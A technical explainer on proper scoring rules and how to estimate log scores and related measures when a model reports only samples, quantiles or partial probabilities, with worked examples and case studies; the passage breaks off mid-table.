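# When the ideal scoring rule cannot be computed from what a model outputs

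## What scoring rules require and what models report

A scoring rule is a function that takes the probabilities a forecaster announced and the outcome that followed, and gives the prediction a numerical score. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a rule in 1950 that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers now use scoring rules to compare forecasts and to fit models. Public forecasting tournaments use them too. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

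An evaluator can apply a scoring rule only if the forecast contains the number that the rule requires, and forecasts often lack it. Suppose two weather models each submit fifty simulated temperatures for noon tomorrow, and the thermometer then reads 17.32 degrees. The evaluator would like to give the better score to the model that placed more probability density at 17.32 (roughly, the probability per degree right around that value), but neither submission contains a density. It may well be that none of the hundred simulated temperatures equals 17.32 exactly, in which case the share of matching samples is zero for both models and does not distinguish them. The density can be estimated from each model's fifty numbers, but only with extra assumptions, which may be wrong. Other scores can be computed easily from the same numbers, so an evaluator needs a reason to prefer one that depends on the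 density at that single point.

### Proper scoring rules

Write P for the distribution that a forecaster announces and Q for the distribution that the forecaster actually believes. (When the forecaster is a model under test, Q is the distribution that generates the data.) Let S(P, y) be the score when y happens, with higher scores better. The expected score is the average over outcomes drawn from Q:

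S(P, Q) = Σ Q(y) S(P, y)

The rule is *proper* if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, which means that no announcement scores higher on average than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this condition, in 1956.

The most obvious scoring rule, the probability given to what happened, does not meet the condition. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Announcing a probability r of rain gives an average score of 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is highest at r = 1, so the forecaster does best by announcing that rain is certain. If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the average is 0.7 log r + 0.3 log(1 − r), which is highest when the forecaster announces the believed probability, r = 0.7.

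Three strictly proper rules matter most in what follows.

- The **log score** is log P(y), the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. For a continuous quantity the density p(y) takes the place of P(y). Higher is better. Its negative, the log loss, is what most machine-learning work minimises.
- The **Brier score** is 2P(y) − Σ P(x)², where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x, including y. Higher is better in this form. Many authors instead report the sum of squared errors, which is one minus this number, so that lower is better.
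- The **continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS, applies to numerical outcomes. It is ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx, where F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than x, and 1{x ≥ y} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Lower is better. For a forecast that names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the absolute error. Its strict propriety holds for forecasts with a finite mean.

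A small example illustrates all three. Three forecasters predict how many power cuts a town will have next month. For simplicity, the number can be at most three. No power cuts occur that month.

| Forecaster | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.92 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
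| B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.05 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

A different forecaster wins under each rule. Forecaster A gave the truth the most probability, so it has the best log score. But A also put 0.60 on one wrong answer, which adds 0.36 to the sum of squares, while B spread its wrong probability thinly and has the best Brier score. The CRPS also depends on how far the wrong probability is from the truth. A's cumulative probability stays at 0.40 from zero to three, which is 0.60 below the step function for the true value, so its CRPS is 3 × 0.60² = 1.08. C has the best CRPS because, although it gave the truth less probability than A or B did, it put all the rest right next to the truth.

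Bickel (2007) explains in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that the reversal between A and B can arise whenever there are more than two outcomes, and he expects students marked this way to find it unfair. The reversal is consistent with propriety, which guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best score on average. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. Every real model is imperfect, so an evaluator who swaps one proper rule for another because the first is hard to compute may also change the ranking.

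### Log loss, Kullback-Leibler divergence and perplexity

Suppose the outcomes really come from Q and a model announces P. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

−Σ Q(y) log P(y) = −Σ Q(y) log Q(y) + Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)]

The first term on the right is the Shannon entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are and does not depend on the forecast. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q, which is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, derive the strict propriety of the log score from this fact. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.916, of which 0.693 is entropy and 0.223 is divergence.

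In practice nobody knows Q, so an evaluator usually cannot split an observed loss this way, and cannot tell from a loss of 0.916 alone whether the model is poor or the coin is fair. But the entropy is the same for every model scored on the same outcomes, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's average loss from another's. The difference estimates which model is closer to Q. The divergence for the Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities, and for the CRPS it is the integrated squared difference between the cumulative distributions.

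Researchers who work on language models usually report the log loss as *perplexity*. A language model gives a probability to each successive token, a word or piece of a word, in light of the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens) )

A model that gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens has an average log loss of log 4 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four candidates each time. Both measures are averaged per token, so they can be compared fairly only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

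### Why many people treat the log score as the ideal

The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. This property is called *locality*. Bernardo (1979) gave the classic defence of it in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. He argued that anyone judging a scientist's conclusions should look solely at how much probability the scientist gave to a small interval around the true value.

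Locality and propriety together almost determine the scoring rule. Suppose the score is a smooth function s of P(y) alone. If honesty is optimal, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must leave the expected score unchanged to first order, so Q(x) s′(Q(x)) must be the same for every outcome x. With three or more outcomes, we can fix one probability and vary another, so q s′(q) must be the same constant for every q, which means s(q) = a log q + b. The argument fails with two outcomes because each probability determines the other, and in that case the Brier score also depends only on P(y). Bickel attributes the result for discrete outcomes to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. Bernardo proved the result for densities, and McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, showed that the discrete result does not need the smoothness assumption.

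The log score summed over a data set is the log likelihood, so fitting a model by maximum likelihood is the same as fitting it to maximise the average log score. The difference between two models' total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the factor by which the data should multiply a Bayesian's odds between them. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace this to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the quantity the weight of evidence. In the power-cut example, the month without a cut multiplies the odds of A against C by 0.40/0.30, or 4/3. The identity is exact when the models are fully specified in advance. If a model has unknown parameters, its likelihood in the ratio is averaged over a prior distribution for those parameters.

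Dawid and Musio also mention communication theory and the choice of models by description length. An ideal code built from P uses −log₂ P(y) bits for the outcome y, so an outcome with probability 1/4 takes two bits. The model with the better log score would compress the data into less space, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in bits, is the average extra length from using a code designed for P on data from Q.

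### The case against

Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's claim about the small interval "subject to debate", and they cite atmospheric scientists who have long wanted scores that are sensitive to distance. If the temperature turns out to be 17.32 degrees, a forecast concentrated at 17 seems better than one concentrated at 5, even if both assign the same density to 17.32. In that case the log score rates the two forecasts equally, while the CRPS gives the one concentrated at 17 a better score.

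A second complaint about log loss is that one surprise can outweigh many good forecasts. Suppose two forecasters answer a hundred yes-or-no questions. The first gives the truth a probability of 0.9 on ninety-nine of them and one in a million on the last, while the second gives the truth 0.8 every time. The first forecaster's total log loss is about 24.2, of which 13.8 comes from the single miss, so the second forecaster wins with 22.3. By the Brier score, scaled so that higher is better, the first forecaster wins 96 to 92. If the first forecaster had said zero instead of one in a million, the log loss would have been infinite regardless of the other ninety-nine answers. Whether this is a defect depends on the application. An insurer might well want a forecaster who gives a real possibility a one-in-a-million chance to fail outright.

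The same sensitivity appears when people fit models. The slope of log p is 1/p, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. Dawid and Musio show that, for this reason, a single contaminated data point can typically pull a maximum-likelihood estimate arbitrarily far. The Brier score avoids this problem in common cases such as estimating the centre of a normal distribution. The log score of a density has a further weakness, because a density has no upper limit. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 machine-learning contest in which entrants submitted densities for quantities that took only discrete values, and the log score encouraged them to put artificially tall spikes on those values.

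Gneiting and Raftery's case study shows how much the choice of rule can matter. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each consisting of five runs of a weather model. The five runs agreed too closely: typical errors were 1.55 times as large as the spread suggested. They turned each set of runs into a normal distribution centred on the runs' mean, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. The best r was 2.41 for the log score and 1.62 for the CRPS. Both rules are proper, yet a forecaster tuned to the log score would report a spread about 50% wider. The likely reason is that the five runs sometimes agree closely and are all wrong. Under a normal forecast, the log loss grows with the square of such a miss, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to it. An improper rule that uses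 the forecast density at the observed value as the score was best at r = 0.05, which is practically a point forecast.

Bolin and Wallin (2019) criticise the CRPS in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. They show that when some outcomes are much harder to predict than others, the hard ones dominate the average score. In one simulation, they drew 2,000 values from normal distributions centred on zero, seven in eight with a variance of 4/7 and the rest with a variance of 4. A "confident" forecaster who always announced the small variance came second on the CRPS, just ahead of a "climatological" forecaster who announced the overall mixture (average losses of 0.54 and 0.55). On the log score, the climatological forecaster beat the confident one by a wider margin (average losses of 1.36 and 1.52).

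Even so, the rules often rank forecasters similarly. Bickel compared them on five years of exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers per question. The rank correlation between Brier and log scores was 0.991 for the whole exam, though it fell as low as 0.906 on individual questions. In an older experiment that he cites, with 72 people forecasting stock prices, the correlation ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 across sessions. Correlations of this size are enough to distinguish good forecasters from poor ones, but two close competitors can easily change places. In *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019) conclude that the choice between locality and sensitivity to distance "appears ultimately subjective". That seems right as far as the theory goes, so practical considerations matter a good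 deal, especially what the model reports.

### What each kind of output supports

The table lists the common forms of output and the scores that an evaluator can compute from each one directly, without further modelling.

| What the model reports | Log score | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution or density | Yes | Yes | Yes, for numerical outcomes |
| Samples | No | An estimate, for discrete outcomes | An estimate |
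| Quantiles | No | Only for events of the form "at most this quantile" | Approximately |
| A lower bound on the likelihood | A bound only | No | No |
| An unnormalised density | Only up to an unknown constant | No | No |
| A few log probabilities | Yes if the outcome is on the list, otherwise an upper limit | Within limits | Within limits, for numerical outcomes |
| Text alone | No | No | No |

When a model reports a full density, the only difficulty is computing the integral in the CRPS, and common distributions have a formula for it. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the CRPS is about 0.23σ when the outcome equals the mean, so a sharper forecast scores better in that case.

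Weather ensembles, Bayesian models fitted by simulation, and neural networks that turn random noise into images or trajectories usually output samples. The CRPS is convenient for these models because it can be written as the average distance between a random draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. Both terms are averages over draws, so researchers can estimate them from samples without a density. The energy score extends the same formula to several dimensions. The log score has no such form because it requires the density at the outcome, a value that may never appear among the samples.

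Quantiles specify a forecast distribution at only a few points. A model whose 10% quantile is 12 degrees and whose 50% quantile is 16 degrees assigns 40% probability to the range between them, but the density at 14 degrees could take almost any value. Evaluators therefore tend to score the quantiles themselves, for which proper scoring rules exist.

Some generative models can compute a lower bound on the log probability of the data, but not the log probability itself. The bound shows that a model is at least that good, but comparing two models' bounds doesn't establish which model is better. If model A's bound is −100 and model B's is −105, the true values might be −99 and −95, which would make B the better model.

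An unnormalised density is a function f(y) proportional to the density p(y), so that p(y) = f(y)/Z for an unknown constant Z. The evaluator can use f to calculate how much more likely one outcome is than another under the model, but the log score also requires log Z, which differs from model to model. Numerical integration can supply Z in one or two dimensions but takes too much computation in high dimensions. The Hyvärinen score avoids Z because it uses only derivatives of log p(y), which don't change when p is multiplied by a constant. In one dimension, it is the second derivative plus half the square of the first, and lower values are better. It is strictly proper under mild conditions on the density, but it can rank forecasters differently from other scoring rules. In Bolin and Wallin's simulation, the confident forecaster came second on the CRPS, third on the log score and last on the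 Hyvärinen score.

Some commercial language models return log probabilities for only a few of the most likely next tokens. Suppose the answer is a single token and the list shows probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, leaving 0.05 for all other tokens. If the correct answer is second on the list, its log score is exactly log 0.25, or −1.39. Its Brier score is 0.0675 minus the sum of the squares of the unlisted probabilities, which is at most 0.0025. If the correct answer is not on the list, its probability is at most 0.05, so its log score is at most −3.0 but has no lower bound. The Brier score still has narrow bounds in this case because it is less sensitive to small probabilities than the log score.

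When an interface returns only text, a single answer is one draw from the model's distribution, which is not enough to compute any of the three scores. An evaluator can sample many answers to the same question or ask the model to state a percentage. Any of the rules can grade that stated probability as a forecast, but it may not match how often the model gives that answer.

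## Estimating a log score by counting matching samples

If the outcomes are discrete, such as a choice among six options, a sample can match the outcome exactly. The obvious way to estimate the log score (higher is better) of a model that only outputs samples is to draw M samples, count the m that match, and take the logarithm of m/M. The share m/M is an unbiased estimator of p, the model's probability for the outcome, meaning that its expected value over repeated sets of M draws is p, but log(m/M) is a biased estimator of log p.

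The estimate log(m/M) fails when no samples match. If p is 0.001 and M is 100, there is a 90% chance of no match, and the estimate is then log 0, which is minus infinity. Raising M makes this less likely but never impossible, and an average that includes minus infinity with any positive probability is itself minus infinity. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) point out in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* that log(m/M) therefore has infinite bias for every p below 1. They work on computer models of human decisions, which can often be used to simulate a person's choice but not to compute its probability.

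An evaluator therefore has to replace log 0 with a finite number, and might hope to choose one that removes the bias.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Suppose the evaluator draws M samples and reports f(m), where f is any function at all. The probability of exactly m matches is C(M, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵐ, where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m draws out of M. The average report is

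E[f(m)] = Σ f(m) C(M, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵐ, summed over m from 0 to M.

This expands to a polynomial in p of degree at most M. For f to be unbiased, the polynomial would have to equal log p for every p between 0 and 1. But as p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, while the polynomial approaches the finite value f(0). So no f is unbiased, however large M is. Using the order of matches and misses does not help either, because the probability of each sequence of M draws is also a polynomial in p.

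By the same argument, the bias for very small p is about f(0) − log p, which is large and positive. Any estimate of this kind therefore scores a model too high when it gave almost no probability to what happened, which is when the log score is supposed to penalize it most. The overestimate grows as that probability shrinks.

Lengyel, in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter*, credits the general theorem to Andrey Kolmogorov, who showed in 1950 that n yes-or-no draws allow unbiased estimates of exactly the polynomials in p of degree n or less. Two draws are therefore enough for p², but no number of draws fixed in advance is enough for log p, which is not a polynomial. Doss and Sethuraman (1989), in *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate*, proved that when no unbiased estimator exists, any sequence of estimators whose biases shrink to zero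 must have variances that grow to infinity.

### The add-one correction

A common repair is to report log((m + 1)/(M + 1)). With 100 draws and no match, this gives −log 101, or −4.62. The estimate is always finite, and its bias depends almost entirely on pM, the expected number of matches. When p is small and M is large, the number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = pM, and van Opheusden and colleagues show that the bias approaches

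e^(−λ) Σ (λᵐ/m!) log(m + 1) − log λ, summed over m from 0 upwards.

| Expected number of matches, pM | Bias of the add-one estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.37 |
| 0.5 | +1.01 |
| 1 | +0.57 |
| 2 | +0.28 |
| 5 | +0.10 |
| 10 | +0.05 |

With five or more expected matches, the bias is small enough for many purposes. With fewer than one, the estimate mostly reflects the constant the evaluator chose. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare this to losing the first hundred bets on a slot machine. The player can infer that the chance of winning is probably below a few per cent, but cannot tell 0.1% from 0.01% or from zero. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to stop playing, but it is very large on a logarithmic scale. A safety tester who has seen no failures in a hundred runs faces the same uncertainty about the failure rate.

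The uncorrected estimate errs in the other direction when matches are plentiful. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of log(m/M) is below log p by about (1 − p)/(2pM), ignoring the remote chance of no match. This bias can be harmless when there are only two possible outcomes, because very small probabilities are then uncommon. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of visual perception, simulates 500 events for each trial and parameter setting, and counts how often the model matches the person in being right or wrong. At p = 0.05, this would give 25 expected matches and a bias of about −0.02.

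### A ranking that comes out backwards

This bias is larger for the model that gave the outcome less probability, so it does not cancel when models are compared and can change which one scores better.

Suppose a common outcome occurs in 95% of cases and a rare one in 5%. A third outcome is possible but never occurs. Model A gives the common outcome a probability of 0.9 and the rare one 0.001. Model B gives them 0.85 and 0.01. Both models assign the remaining probability to the third outcome. An evaluator draws 100 samples per case from each model and applies the add-one correction.

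| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True log score when the common outcome occurs | −0.105 | −0.163 |
| Expected estimate | −0.105 | −0.162 |
| True log score when the rare outcome occurs | −6.91 | −4.61 |
| Expected estimate | −4.55 | −4.04 |
| **True mean log score** | **−0.445** | **−0.385** |
| **Expected estimate of the mean** | **−0.327** | **−0.356** |

Model B is better by 0.061 per case, but the estimates put A ahead by 0.029. Almost all of the error comes from the rare outcome. In 100 draws, that outcome appears 0.1 times on average for A and once for B, so the correction adds 2.36 points to A's score on it and only 0.56 to B's. A larger test set makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong order, because it brings the averages closer to these misleading values. More samples per case do help, and the expected estimates become equal at about M = 300. At M = 1,000 they are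 −0.417 for A and −0.382 for B, which is the right order with a little over half the true gap.

Changing the correction does not fix the problem, because the ranking depends on an arbitrary constant. If the evaluator counts zero matches as half a match and leaves other counts alone, A still leads at M = 100, scoring −0.362 to B's −0.387. If the evaluator instead counts zero matches as a thousandth of a match, B leads on the same data, but by 0.142, more than twice the true gap.

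### Drawing until the first match

The impossibility proof assumes that the evaluator fixes the number of draws in advance. *Inverse binomial sampling* drops that assumption. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the sampling plan in 1945 for estimating how common a rare trait is, and van Opheusden and colleagues showed how well it works for fitting simulation models. For each test case, the evaluator does the following:

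1. Draw samples from the model, one at a time, until one matches the outcome that occurred.
2. Call the number of that draw K.
3. Report −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)), or zero if the first draw matched.

A match on the second draw gives a score of −1, on the third −1.5, on the tenth −2.83 and on the hundredth −5.18. The evaluator then averages these scores over the test cases, as with ordinary log scores.

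The proof that this is unbiased is short. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all miss, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average report is therefore

−Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, summed over k from 1 to infinity,

and this is the Taylor series of log p around p = 1. It converges for every p above zero, up to and including 1. For p = 1/2, the reports are 0 half the time, −1 a quarter of the time, −1.5 an eighth of the time and so on, and they average −0.693, which is log(1/2).

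This is consistent with Kolmogorov's theorem because the number of draws has no upper limit, so the average can be an infinite series instead of a polynomial. Lengyel proves that this sampling plan allows unbiased estimates of exactly the functions that have a power series around p = 1. Since the coefficients of such a series are unique, the terms 1/k are the only ones that work for the logarithm.

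The variance of the report is Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A single report can easily be off by more than a point, but the noise does not grow without limit for improbable outcomes, as the bias of the add-one estimate does. Averaging also reduces the noise, because over N test cases the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of N, while a bias would grow in proportion to N. The evaluator can estimate the variance of each report from the draws, as 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/(K − 1)². Van Opheusden and colleagues checked in simulations that error bars built this way have the right width.

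Repeating the procedure R times and averaging the results cuts the maximum variance to π²/(6R). Pooling the draws is better. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, considers an evaluator who keeps drawing until the r-th match, at draw N, and reports −(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1)). This estimate is also unbiased, and its variance is below 1/(r − 1) for any p. Twenty separate runs produce the same kind of data as one run to the twentieth match, but averaging their reports gives a variance of up to 0.082, while the variance with Mendo's formula is below 0.053.

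The average number of draws to the first match is 1/p, so the procedure draws more samples when the outcome was improbable. In the example above, model A needs about 51 draws per case on average and model B about six. For 1,000 test cases, that is about 57,000 draws in total, compared with 200,000 for the fixed plan that ranked the models in the wrong order. The standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.026. Even with exact probabilities it would be 0.016, because the mix of common and rare outcomes varies between test sets. The evaluator could therefore expect B to lead by slightly more than two standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

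### Three case studies

Van Opheusden and colleagues compared the two sampling plans on models from cognitive science. They simulated 100 data sets from artificial participants for each of 80 to 120 known parameter settings, then searched for the parameters with the highest estimated log likelihood. This tests how errors in the scores affect the fitted parameters, as well as the bias of a single score, because an optimiser may amplify those errors or smooth them out.

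In the first task, a participant judges 600 times whether a pattern tilts left or right. The model's parameters are the level of sensory noise, a preference for one side, and the *lapse rate*, the share of trials on which the participant guesses. The likelihood has an exact formula, which makes this task a good test. With fewer than 20 fixed samples per trial (and the add-one correction), estimates of the noise were strongly biased. Estimating the lapse rate took about 100 samples per trial, and at one setting even that was not enough. Inverse binomial sampling gave reasonable estimates of both with a single run per trial, which took 2.22 draws on average, and two or three runs came close to the accuracy of the exact formula. For the side preference, one fixed sample per trial was as good as the exact formula.

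Rare responses matter a lot for estimating the lapse rate, for example. A participant who guesses on 1% of trials will sometimes answer a very easy question incorrectly, and the model gives that answer a probability of only about 0.005. A few such trials provide most of the information about the lapse rate, but their log scores are the ones that a fixed number of samples estimates worst.

In the second task, which has 400 trials, the participant must say which of six patterns changed between two displays. At the setting the researchers examined closely, fixed sampling underestimated the sensory noise with fewer than 50 samples per trial, and it underestimated the lapse rate even with 100. Inverse binomial sampling had relatively little bias there, although across all settings it also misjudged the lapse rate somewhat. In both of these tasks, the researchers could check how good the fitted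 parameters were. Parameters found with inverse binomial sampling came within one or two points of the best achievable log likelihood, while fixed sampling lost much more than a point even with many samples. Researchers often treat a difference of five to ten points as strong evidence for one theory over another, so the losses from fixed sampling could decide a comparison.

The third task is a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The model picks a move by searching a tree of possible continuations, with some randomness, and nobody can compute the probability of a given move. Each data set had 100 positions drawn from 5,482 that had come up in games between people. Fixed sampling underestimated the randomness in the model's evaluation of moves even with 100 samples per position, but inverse binomial sampling estimated it correctly with about a quarter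 as many. For the threshold at which the model discards unpromising moves, inverse binomial sampling was about as accurate as fixed sampling while using half the samples. For the third parameter, the rate at which the model overlooks features of the board, both methods were biased and had similar errors.

These tests come from the paper that proposed the method, and they use problems that allow at most about a hundred draws per case. According to the same paper, fixed sampling has lower variance, and it gives a slightly better trade-off between variance and computation once M is so large that bias no longer matters. But how large M must be depends on the smallest p in the data, which the evaluator does not know.

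### When waiting costs too much

Matching an outcome that has probability p under the model takes 1/p draws on average. If the model is perfect, so that each outcome y occurs with the probability P(y) that the model gives it, the expected number of draws per case is Σ P(y) × 1/P(y), which equals the number of possible outcomes. A question with six options therefore takes six draws on average. A paragraph of free text has an astronomical number of possible outcomes, so an evaluator who queries a language model repeatedly can use the method only for short answers or broad categories of answer. A worse model can require far more draws, and if it gives the actual outcome zero probability, the procedure never stops.

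Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest two safeguards. One is to build a small lapse rate into the model. If the model chooses at random among six options 1% of the time, every option has a probability of at least 1/600. A lapse rate is often realistic in a model of a human participant, but it is more questionable for somebody else's forecasting system, because the evaluator would then be scoring a mixture of the system and random guessing.

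The other safeguard is to process all test cases in parallel, drawing one sample at a time for each case that is still unmatched, and to stop when the running total falls below the score of uniform guessing. This adds almost no bias for a model that is clearly better than chance. In the tilt task, only 2% of evaluations reached the threshold.

A limit on the number of draws for each case is riskier. If the evaluator stops after 100 misses and reports −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), the average report is the series for log p cut off after 100 terms, which is again a polynomial. For p = 0.001, this average is −5.09, whereas log p is −6.91. In the earlier example, this limit would make model A score higher again, at −0.355 against −0.374.

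The same truncated series appears in research on training language models on problems with checkable answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, standard reinforcement learning raises p, while maximum likelihood would raise log p and so put more weight on hard problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that makes N attempts at each problem and averages the training signal over only the successful ones. The resulting update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the series cut off after N terms. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, proves a result closely related to the impossibility result. If the weight on the successful attempts depends only on how many there were, its average effect is a polynomial in p of degree at most N − 1, whereas the gradient of log p needs the weight 1/p.

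In the truncated method, the average weight is 1/p multiplied by the chance of at least one success in N attempts. With 100 attempts, that chance is 0.63 for a problem with p = 0.01 and 0.10 for one with p = 0.001, so the hardest problems lose most of their intended weight. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing a fixed budget of attempts unevenly among problems, and reports updates closer to the exact likelihood gradient in a controlled image-classification test. Zheng doubts that training should aim for closeness to log p, since heavier weights on rare successes also make the updates noisier. An evaluator who wants to report a log score has less freedom to choose a different target, because the score is log p itself.

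This method assumes that a sample can match the outcome exactly. If the outcome is a temperature of 17.32 degrees on a continuous scale, the evaluator would draw samples forever without finding a match. The evaluator can instead accept any sample within a small distance of the outcome, but a narrower tolerance requires more samples and a wider one loses detail in the forecast.

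## Turning samples of one quantity into a density

Counting the samples that fall near the outcome gives a rough estimate of the density there. If 8 of 50 simulated temperatures fall within half a degree of the observed 17.32, about 16% of the model's probability lies in a band one degree wide, so the density is about 0.16 per degree. This estimate jumps whenever a sample crosses the edge of the band, so evaluators usually give each sample a weight that decreases smoothly with its distance from the outcome. Below, the log score is log p(y), with higher values better, and the log loss is its negative.

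### Kernel density estimates

For samples X₁, …, X_M, the kernel density estimate at y is

p̂(y) = (1/(Mh)) Σ K((y − Xᵢ)/h)

where K is a density centred on zero, usually the standard normal, and h is the bandwidth. This amounts to placing a small normal curve with standard deviation h on every sample and averaging the curves.

The result depends heavily on h. Over repeated sets of samples, the average of p̂(y) is the model's density blurred by the bump, which for small h is about p(y) + ½h²p″(y). The estimate is therefore too low on average at a peak, where the density curves downwards, and too high in valleys and tails. A narrower bump reduces this bias, but then fewer samples contribute at any one point, and the variance grows in proportion to 1/(Mh). Since the squared bias grows as h⁴, the total error is smallest when h shrinks like M^(−1/5). Silverman's rule, named after the statistician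 Bernard Silverman, fills in the constant for the case where the true density is normal:

h = 1.06 σ̂ M^(−1/5)

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the samples. For fifty temperatures with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.97 degrees. For 20,000 temperatures it gives 0.29 degrees, so using 400 times as many samples only narrows the bump to about a third of its width.

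Silverman's rule is designed to keep the squared error small, which is a poor guide for the log score. In the tails the true density and the estimate are both close to zero, so the squared error is tiny even if one is a thousand times the other, but the log score depends on that ratio. Suppose the outcome is 3 degrees above the highest of the fifty temperatures. If we count only the nearest sample, which contributes most, halving the bandwidth from 0.97 degrees lowers the log score from −9.6 to −23.2, even though the bandwidth is an arbitrary setting. The average bias formula is little help here. The estimate in the far tail is slightly too high on average, but most sets of fifty samples contain nothing that far out, and for those sets the estimate is far too low.

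For some distributions, a normal kernel gives an estimate whose expected Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite at any bandwidth. *Use of Cross-validation Bayes Factors to Test Equality of Two Densities* (2020) recounts an example that the statistician Peter Hall gave in 1987, in which the true density is a Cauchy distribution. Far from the samples, the log loss grows with the square of the distance, and the Cauchy distribution's tails are so heavy that the average squared distance is infinite. Hall's remedy was a kernel with heavier tails. The same work found that the normal kernel gave somewhat more stable results when the true tails were light, so the evaluator has to guess how heavy the tails are before choosing a kernel.

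### An honest forecast can lose

Smoothing also adds spread. If a forecast has variance v and the kernel is normal with a fixed standard deviation h, the density estimated from a very large number of samples has variance v + h².

Suppose the outcomes come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator uses a bandwidth of 0.5. An honest forecaster submits samples from N(0, 1), which the evaluator grades as N(0, 1.25). A rival submits samples from N(0, 0.75), which the evaluator grades as N(0, 1), the true distribution. The rival therefore gets the best possible expected log score, −1.419, while the honest forecaster gets −1.431. The log score is still proper for the smoothed density, but the whole procedure, including the smoothing, is not proper for the distribution that the forecaster sampled from.

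A gap of 0.012 is small, and the rival's expected lead would reach two standard errors only after about 600 outcomes. But the gap grows quickly with the bandwidth. If h = 1, the evaluator grades the honest forecast as N(0, 2), with an expected score of −1.516. A forecaster who always submits zero, and so claims to be certain, has a higher expected score, −1.419. More samples do not remove the gap in either case, because the bandwidth stays the same.

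With Silverman's rule, the bandwidth shrinks as the number of samples grows. It is also proportional to σ̂, so submitting the same number every time no longer works. For normal forecasts, the rule inflates the variance by about 23% with 50 samples, 7% with 1,000 and 2% with 20,000. A bandwidth of 0.5 is therefore close to what the rule gives for 50 samples from N(0, 1), though random error in the estimate also matters at that sample size.

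### Which approximations converge

Krüger and colleagues studied this problem for Bayesian forecasting models. Such a model has unknown parameters θ, and its forecast averages over the values of θ that are plausible given past data. The usual software samples those values with a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which each draw depends on the one before. At every step, the software can also draw an outcome X from the distribution the model implies for the current θ. The modeller gets a list of parameter draws and a list of outcome samples, typically thousands or tens of thousands long.

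They call an approximation *consistent* for a scoring rule if its divergence from the model's exact forecast distribution goes to zero as the chain gets longer. For the log score, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the model forecasts well. A bad approximation to a bad model may happen to score better than the exact distribution, in which case they recommend fixing the model.

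They compared four approximations:

- The **mixture of parameters** averages the densities that the model gives for each parameter draw: p̂(y) = (1/m) Σ p(y | θᵢ).
- The **empirical distribution** puts probability 1/m on each outcome sample.
- The **kernel density estimate** smooths the outcome samples.
- The **Gaussian fit** replaces the samples with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

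The conditions for each to be consistent depend on the scoring rule. The table includes the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which is based on the forecast's mean and variance.

| Approximation | Log score | CRPS | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of parameters | Proved for a bounded range and a continuous, positive density | Any forecast with a finite mean | Any forecast with a finite, positive variance |
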